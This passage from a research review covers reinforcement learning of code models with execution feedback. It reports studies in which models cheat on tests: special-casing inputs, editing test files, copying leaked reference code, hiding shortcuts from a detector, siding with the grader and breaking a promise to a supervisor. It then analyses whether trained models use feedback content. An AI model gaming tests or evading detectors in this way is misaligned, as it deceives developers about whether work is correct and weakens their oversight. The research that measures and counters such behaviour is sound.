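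GPT-5 cheated on 54% of SWE-bench software tasks whose tests contained two contradictory assertions. It cheated on 76% when the tests had a single wrong expected value, but on only 2.9% of contest problems altered the same way. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that a function returned a different answer the second time it received the same input.

Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. The models are from 2025, and the contradictory tasks can't be passed honestly, so the rates don't show how often models cheat on ordinary work.

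Jiang and colleagues measured exploitation while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO over three turns, basing the reward only on the visible tests. On held-out problems, 82 to 91% of the passing programs cheated, and only 5 to 8% of all attempts passed without cheating. The cheating rate is high partly because the prompts were designed to elicit it, with instructions to pass "by any means necessary".

The effect of that wording depended on whether the model could edit the tests. In a separate check with read-only tests and no training, removing the permission to cheat lowered the share of attempts that took a shortcut from 22% to 0.9%. When the model could edit the test file, the share was 16.3% with the permission and 19.5% without it, so access to the tests evidently mattered more there than permission to cheat.

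Cheating can spread quickly when honest success is rare. *Kevin* (2025), which used multi-turn reinforcement learning to write programs for graphics processors, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model copied the reference implementation or wrapped it in error-handling code. If one sample in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 this way and the rest earn 0, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of about 2.65, and no other sample in the group has a positive advantage. Switching to a 32-billion-parameter model helped, but that model still sometimes optimized only the trivial operations and left the important one to the existing library, until the developers gave zero reward to any program that used the library's functional operators.

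Agents that work on whole projects can find the answer in more places. In an early training run for *Maco-RL* (2026), agents recovered the target code from leftover build folders, package archives and caches. In one environment, this happened in 12% of all attempts and 43% of those that earned a positive reward. Hidden tests do little to catch this because the recovered code may well be correct. The developers removed the leaks they identified and protected the test files from changes.

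A loop can also favour the wrong program without training or any attempt to cheat. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise patches, and sometimes the visible tests, which it had also written, for up to 15 rounds. Of the 22 patches that newly passed the visible tests, 14 failed the hidden official tests and eight passed. The loop solved only five more issues overall, because one of those eight patches had already been correct and the loop broke two other correct patches.

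Reinforcement learning may make models more likely to follow a bad test. *COBALT* (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two public tests and found that models trained on multi-turn code made wrong edits to satisfy the faulty feedback. To counter this, it added episodes with deliberately faulty tests to the training data.

### What separate tests and penalties cost

Keeping the reward tests out of the feedback prevents direct copying but gives the model less information, which lowered the 70B RLEF model's score by about 3 points. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests completely reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered honest performance. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code that recognized a particular test.

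Hiding details doesn't reliably prevent overfitting either. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude only whether the test had passed, 14 revised patches passed it, compared with 22 when Claude saw the details. Eight of the 14 still failed the official tests, and the number of correct patches fell from eight to six.

Another option is to let a model flag a faulty task and stop without passing it. When Zhong and colleagues did this, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original tasks also dropped, but by a relatively small amount.

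Penalties require a way to detect cheating. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on the model's internal activity while it wrote code. The detector gives each program a score s from 0 to 1, and the reward becomes:

R = (1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0) − λ × s

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. These are the results for one version of the detector in one of the training settings:

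| Penalty, λ | Passing programs that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

A weak penalty fails because cheating can still earn more than failing honestly. With λ at 0.5, a cheat that the detector identifies with certainty earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns at most 0. With λ at 10, the same cheat earns −9.

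With strong penalties for cheating, only 16 to 17% of attempts honestly passed both the visible and hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6% without a penalty. This means that many programs that passed the visible tests honestly were still wrong, so a penalty for cheating doesn't replace hidden tests.

The model can also learn to avoid a detector. A simpler detector, based on the words in the final files, worked at first. By step 240, the model had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and the detector missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. Cheating had returned to 46% of passing programs. The detector based on the model's internal activity remained accurate in these experiments, but they lasted only up to 360 steps and didn't test deliberate attacks on it.

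Tan used a simpler penalty in the multi-turn run, subtracting 0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing the proof. Fixed rules like these are easy to apply, but they would miss both the constant zero and the helper call.

### Does the model learn to side with the grader?

A model that exploits tests may have learned only a few tricks, or it may have learned to look for whatever earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases using four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

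Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used that style shows whose preference the model follows. The documents described both preferences because a model told only the grader's preference might assume that users wanted the same thing.

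Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer agentic ones. The checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the company's leadership.

A second experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete a programming job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

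| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. Its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended on believing that honesty would be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit unit-test files during reinforcement learning on code. On short Python tasks, it shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have learned something broader than one exploit.

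The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues did not isolate multi-turn code training from the rest of that run, so it is unknown whether showing a model its test results between attempts makes it prioritize satisfying the grader more than single-attempt training would.

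## Do trained models use what the feedback says?

Trained models use some of the feedback's content, because their repairs succeed less often when researchers replace the feedback with a message from another problem. But much of the rise in multi-turn scores comes from better first programs, and in one run on Dafny almost every success came on the first attempt. Few studies measure the two effects separately.

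### Three sources of a higher score

Training could raise a model's score on tasks like `has_close` in at least three ways. The model may write the sorting version on its first attempt. It may still start with the neighbours-only version, then try something different, such as comparing every pair, whatever the message contains. Or, after the same start, it may use the failing input, where a 5 sits between 1 and 1.2, to add the missing comparison. Only the third uses the content of the feedback. The second and third can produce the same program, so the repaired code alone doesn't show which one happened.

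| Source of the gain | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Better first attempts | The score after one program |
| More varied later attempts | Repairs that still succeed after a placebo or a message from another problem |
| Repairs aimed at the reported fault | The drop in successful repairs when such a message replaces the real one |

The first source is the easiest to separate. If f is the share of tasks solved at the first attempt and r is the share of failures that the model later repairs, then:

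final score = f + (1 − f) × r

A model with f = 30% and r = 20% reaches a final score of 44%. If training raises f to 50% and leaves r unchanged, the final score rises to 60%, though the model repairs no better than before. Later attempts add fewer points, 10 instead of 14, because fewer failures remain.

Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, call r *conditional recovery*. They report it for several trained versions of the model GLM-4.7-Flash on 26 C++ tasks, with four trials of each. One version succeeded in 36.5% of trials in the first round and repaired 15.2% of its failures (10 of 66). Another succeeded in 23.1% at first and repaired 21.2% of its failures (17 of 80). These counts are small, so the difference in repair rates could be chance. The version that did better in the first round also probably had harder failures left to repair.

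Conditional recovery can also be high because the feedback supplies details that were missing from the prompt. A reference model called Luna solved 24.0% of the same tasks at first and then repaired 53.2% of its failures. Its prompts lacked details of the required interface, which Mishra and colleagues had derived from the tests and included in the prompts for the trained versions. Luna may therefore have failed because it lacked those details, then found them in the test output.

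### Shuffled feedback

An early study, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), used feedback written by people to test whether the content matters. It started with the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen-Mono and the 321 MBPP problems that the model had failed in all 30 attempts. For each problem, annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to correct and explained what was wrong and how to fix it. For one program meant to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list, the annotator pointed out that it also counted zero and negative numbers.

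The model then tried to repair the programs, either with the right explanations or with the same explanations shuffled between problems:

| Feedback | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| For this program | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| For another program | 0.4% | 4.0% |

Both conditions had a failed program, an explanation and the same number of attempts, so the difference in results came from the content of the explanation. How much the right explanation helped is less clear, because a wrong one can also lead the model to try to fix a fault that isn't there. A placebo would have separated these two effects. The annotators' explanations also included how to fix the program, which Python error messages seldom do.

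This was the model before any training in repair. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy on human explanations and corrections for 44 problems. The copy scored 19% pass@1 and 47% pass@10 on 128 other problems. The researchers didn't repeat the shuffling with it, so it may have learned to follow explanations better or just to write better corrections. A correct repair alone doesn't show that a model used the explanation. In the same paper, when InstructGPT wrote both the explanation and the repair, the repair was often correct even though the explanation was wrong.

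### RLEF with messages from other problems

Gehring and colleagues ran a similar test on models they had trained with RLEF. For each problem, they picked another problem at random, ran a wrong solution to that second problem on its public tests, and put the output in the prompt. After a failed attempt at `has_close`, the model might read that a vowel-counting program had returned 2 when the test expected 3.

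The real public tests still determined when the rollout ended, so any message meant that the last program had failed. The swap removed only the details of the failure.

When Gehring and colleagues gave the 8B and 70B models the wrong messages, both repaired far fewer of their errors. Pass@1 also fell, and it fell further with more turns. With real feedback, the chance of a correct program kept rising with the number of turns. A model that ignored the messages and kept writing new programs would have done equally well in both conditions, so the trained models must have been using them.

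Without useful feedback, pass@10 fell only slightly, and at least one of a model's ten rollouts per problem usually still reached a correct program. Gehring and colleagues conclude that the models then fall back on writing a series of different programs, some of which happen to be right.

The trained models make larger edits, which fits this account. Gehring and colleagues measured the edits with chrF, a score for how many short strings of characters two texts share. A model that changes more has more chances to hit on a correct program, with or without a useful message. So the experiment supports both targeted repair, because wrong messages lower performance, and varied resampling, because the drop is not very large over ten rollouts.

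The evidence for variety is the weaker of the two, because pass@10 hides differences that pass@1 shows. Suppose a rollout on some problem succeeds 40% of the time with real feedback and 25% with wrong feedback. Wrong feedback then lowers pass@1 by 15 points but pass@10 by only 5, from 99.4% to 94.4%. Ten rollouts also include ten first programs, which the model writes before it receives any message. Larger edits aren't conclusive either, since a model that reads a timeout message correctly may have to replace its whole algorithm.

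The evidence for targeted repair also has a gap, because Gehring and colleagues didn't test a placebo such as "Give it another try" on the models they had trained with feedback. A model that has learned to rely on its feedback may be misled by a message about vowels and do worse than it would with no details at all. The fall in pass@1 therefore combines the loss of useful information with any harm from false information.

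They did use that sentence in a separate training run. An 8B model went through the same reinforcement learning, but instead of test output it received only the request to try again. These are the percentages of CodeContests problems solved with up to three programs:

| Training of the 8B model | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Single attempts | 10.2 | 10.9 |
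| Three attempts without feedback | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| RLEF | 17.2 | 16.0 |

On the test problems, training on three attempts without feedback was no better than training on one, so RLEF's gain is unlikely to have come just from longer rollouts. But the three-attempt run without feedback also dropped the rule that a rollout ends when a program passes the public tests. The model always had to write three programs, even if the first was right, and the last one determined the reward. It couldn't see how its programs had failed or whether they had failed at all, and it could replace a working program with a broken one. The gap of about 5 points therefore can't be attributed to the missing failure details alone.

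In their conclusion, Gehring and colleagues attribute a major part of the gain to better first programs and more varied later ones, but they also credit the models' response to the feedback.

### Success without repair in Dafny

In the multi-turn run in Tan's thesis on Dafny, the model's score rose substantially with hardly any repair. Tan trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on the filtered Dafny tasks, with up to four attempts at each. After a failure, the next prompt contained the task, the latest program and the verifier's messages about it. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to a peak of 32.5%.

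Tan then counted when the successes came in a set of logged rollouts:

| | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 800 | 320 |
| Verified at the first attempt | 242 | 87 |
| Failed at the first attempt | 558 | 233 |
| Verified at a later attempt | 14 | 3 |

On the training tasks, 94.5% of the successful rollouts succeeded on the first attempt. When the first attempt failed, the model recovered in 14 of 558 cases (2.5%), although it had up to three more attempts. On held-out tasks, it recovered in 1.3% of cases.

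The average number of attempts, an independent check, fell from 3.86 to 3.14 on held-out tasks during training, and better first programs account for nearly the whole decline. The final model solved 31.1% of the tasks. If every success had come at the first attempt and every failure had used all four, the average would have been 0.311 × 1 + 0.689 × 4 = 3.07. Tan instead interprets the decline as a sign that the model was using its repair budget more efficiently.

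The model learned, in part, how to format its answers. The environment accepted programs only as JSON, a structured text format, and the share of held-out attempts that were not valid JSON fell from about 70% to 1 to 2% over training. The share that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, but the share that passed verification reached only about 10%.

In 52.5% of the training rollouts that failed at first, a later attempt was empty or nearly empty. In one example, the first attempt contained a substantive loop, but Dafny couldn't prove its *invariant*, a statement that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The model could have changed the starting value or the invariant, but its second attempt was just an empty pair of braces, and its third and fourth were blank.

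A rare success shows how the messages could have helped. The task was to find the largest number in an array, and the first invariant was too weak to prove that the result was the maximum. The fourth attempt included the two facts the proof needed: the result occurs in the part of the array checked so far, and nothing in that part is larger.

Tan's reward may have contributed to the low rate of recovery. It multiplied the value of a success by 0.75 for each extra attempt. A success at the fourth attempt still earned about 0.42, far more than the 0.1 for a program that compiled but failed verification, so the discount alone gave little incentive to stop trying. The 0.1 may have been a bigger problem, because the empty braces in the example compiled and so, under the published rule, earned as much as a serious program with one flaw in its proof.

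The short history probably made the collapse hard to reverse. Each prompt showed only the latest program, so after submitting the empty braces, the model could no longer see its original loop. It had to start its third attempt from an empty program and the messages about it. RLEF keeps all earlier attempts in the prompt, which at least leaves the better program available.

Successful repairs were also too rare for the model to learn much from them. The logged training rollouts contain 17 first-attempt successes for every successful repair, so most of the reward went to writing correct first programs.

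The remaining tasks may also have been too hard. Tan had removed the easy and exploitable ones, and a task the model had already failed was probably among the hardest of the rest. Without a blind-resampling condition, nobody can tell whether 2.5% is a poor result. If three fresh attempts would have solved 10% of the same failures, the feedback loop was doing harm, whereas a rate of 1% would mean the model was benefiting from the messages.

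### Rising curves from μCode and MURPHY

Papers on other training methods often cite a score that rises with each turn as evidence that the model uses feedback. Jain and colleagues do so for μCode. With 1B models, the share of problems solved by a given turn rose clearly for μCode, but only marginally for the untrained model and for one fine-tuned on successful rollouts.

Each turn gave the model five more programs to choose from, so blind resampling would also produce some rise. The other models had the same number of chances but gained less, so μCode's later programs must have been better or more varied. But μCode's training target doesn't depend on the feedback, and Jain and colleagues didn't test the model with a placebo or a wrong message.

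*MURPHY* reports scores at one, three and five attempts, which at least makes it possible to take out the first attempt. The next table shows its lead over untrained Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, in percentage points:

| Problems | 1 attempt | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 5.8 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Hard | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

MURPHY presents the growing lead on hard problems as a sign that the benefits of training compound over several attempts. But 3.6 points of that 5.1-point lead are present before the model has seen any feedback, and on medium problems the lead is no larger after five attempts than after one.

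For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, MURPHY's lead over the untrained model across all difficulty levels grew from 4.9 points at the first attempt to 6.8 after three. The recovery rate, which is the gain from later attempts divided by the share of problems failed at first, was about 9% before training and 13% after. If MURPHY had kept the untrained model's recovery rate, its lead after three attempts would have been 4.4 points. So about two thirds of the final lead came from better first programs and a third from better recovery.

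The developers also tested a version of this model on HumanEval in three feedback loops. It beat the untrained model in all three, which they attribute to better use of feedback. But the trained version solved 82.3% of the problems in one attempt, more than the 80.1% the untrained model reached after three attempts with feedback in Reflexion. Two more attempts in that loop added only 2 points for the trained version and nearly 6 for the untrained one.

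MURPHY's recovery rate rose, so the training may well have taught the model some repair. But the rate can also rise because the model's attempts are more varied or its programming is better in general, and only a resampling or placebo condition could distinguish these effects from use of the feedback.

### Recovery from failed patches

The clearest evidence that training can make a retry with feedback more useful than a fresh attempt comes from real software issues. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to recover from its own failed patches. When a patch fails the tests, the system restores the project to its original state and prompts the model to try again, with the failed patch and the test output in the prompt. Each attempt has its own reward, so a successful second attempt doesn't raise the reward for the failed patch. The training update compares all attempts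 at the same issue, first and second, with one another.

The comparison model had ordinary GRPO training on single attempts. All versions then had up to two attempts at the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | Solved at first | Solved within two | Share of failures recovered | Second attempt with feedback or fresh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% | Fresh did better |
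| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% | Fresh did better |
| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% | Feedback did better |

The last column matters most. For the untrained model and the GRPO model, two independent attempts beat one attempt and a repair, much as in the experiments on small models without repair training. After FC-SWE, one attempt and a repair did better at the same budget. GRPO also raised the recovery rate, by 4 points, but two independent attempts still did better, so a higher recovery rate alone doesn't show that using feedback is the better choice.

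Better first attempts still account for more than half of FC-SWE's lead over GRPO. If the FC-SWE model had GRPO's recovery rate, it would have solved about 50.9% of the issues within two attempts. So about 2.4 points of its 4.3-point lead came from better first attempts and 1.9 from better recovery.

Two further comparisons suggest that the content of the feedback matters. The trained model recovered more often when given the failed patch and the test output than when given the patch alone. In a separate training run, Liufu and colleagues kept the second attempts but left the failed patch and its test output out of the prompt. Training with that information improved recovery more than training on the extra attempts alone. This second comparison is a cleaner test than RLEF's run without feedback, because a successful patch ended the rollout in both versions.

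The result comes from only one small model, and the same verifier supplied the feedback and checked the patch. There were no hidden tests, so a patch could pass by overfitting to the reported cases.

Tao and colleagues found a similar rise in recovery for ExecCritic's repairer. With the same tests from the trained tester, training the repairer raised the loop's net gain from 7% to 14% of the first-round failures. The experiment didn't compare the loop with fresh attempts.

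### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet compared trained models under real, placebo, mismatched and no feedback. Such an experiment would start with one base model and train one copy on single attempts and another on several attempts with feedback, using the same number of programs for each. Each model, including the untrained one, would then write one program for every problem. The researchers would set aside the solved problems and save the failed programs from the rest.

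Every model would then retry each of its failures under four conditions: real feedback, the placebo, no feedback (blind resampling) and mismatched feedback. The first three would work as in the experiments on untrained models. The fourth would pair the failed program with a message from another problem, so a failed `has_close` might come with "Input 'banana': expected 3, got 2".

Each condition would allow the same number of retries, and a second comparison would use an equal number of tokens. Hidden tests would score the results. Verma argues that a loop should be credited only with what it achieves beyond the same number of uninformed attempts. The placebo could also match the length and layout of real feedback, as İşcan's did, so that a longer prompt couldn't explain the difference.

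The gap between real feedback and the placebo would measure how much the model gains from the details in the feedback. If that gap is wider after multi-turn training than after single-attempt training, the model has learned to use those details. If recovery rises equally with real feedback and with the placebo, the gain comes from more varied retries or from better programming. If a mismatched message does worse than the placebo, that would show that the model follows feedback even when it is wrong.

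A model that solves more problems on the first attempt will have harder failures left, so the researchers would need a second comparison that gives every model the same failed programs. These could come from problems that every model had failed. Scores on each model's own failures would still matter, because those are the ones it has to repair in use.

The four conditions exist already, but in separate studies. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which studies robot-control programs, includes a mismatched condition scored only on failures. Feedback written for a different type of failure did as well as feedback for the right type, scoring an estimated 0.8 points higher (95% confidence interval from 4.8 points lower to 6.3 points higher). The right type could therefore still help by up to 4.8 points, about what a failing test added over a fixed notice in the comparison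 by Dai and colleagues.

Sample size is therefore a practical obstacle. If the conditions use different problems, an experiment needs about 900 failures in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 15% to 20% at the 5% significance level. Using the same failures in every condition would reduce that number. The CodeContests test set has only 165 problems, and FC-SWE's model failed to solve about 290 of the 500 SWE-bench issues on its first attempt.
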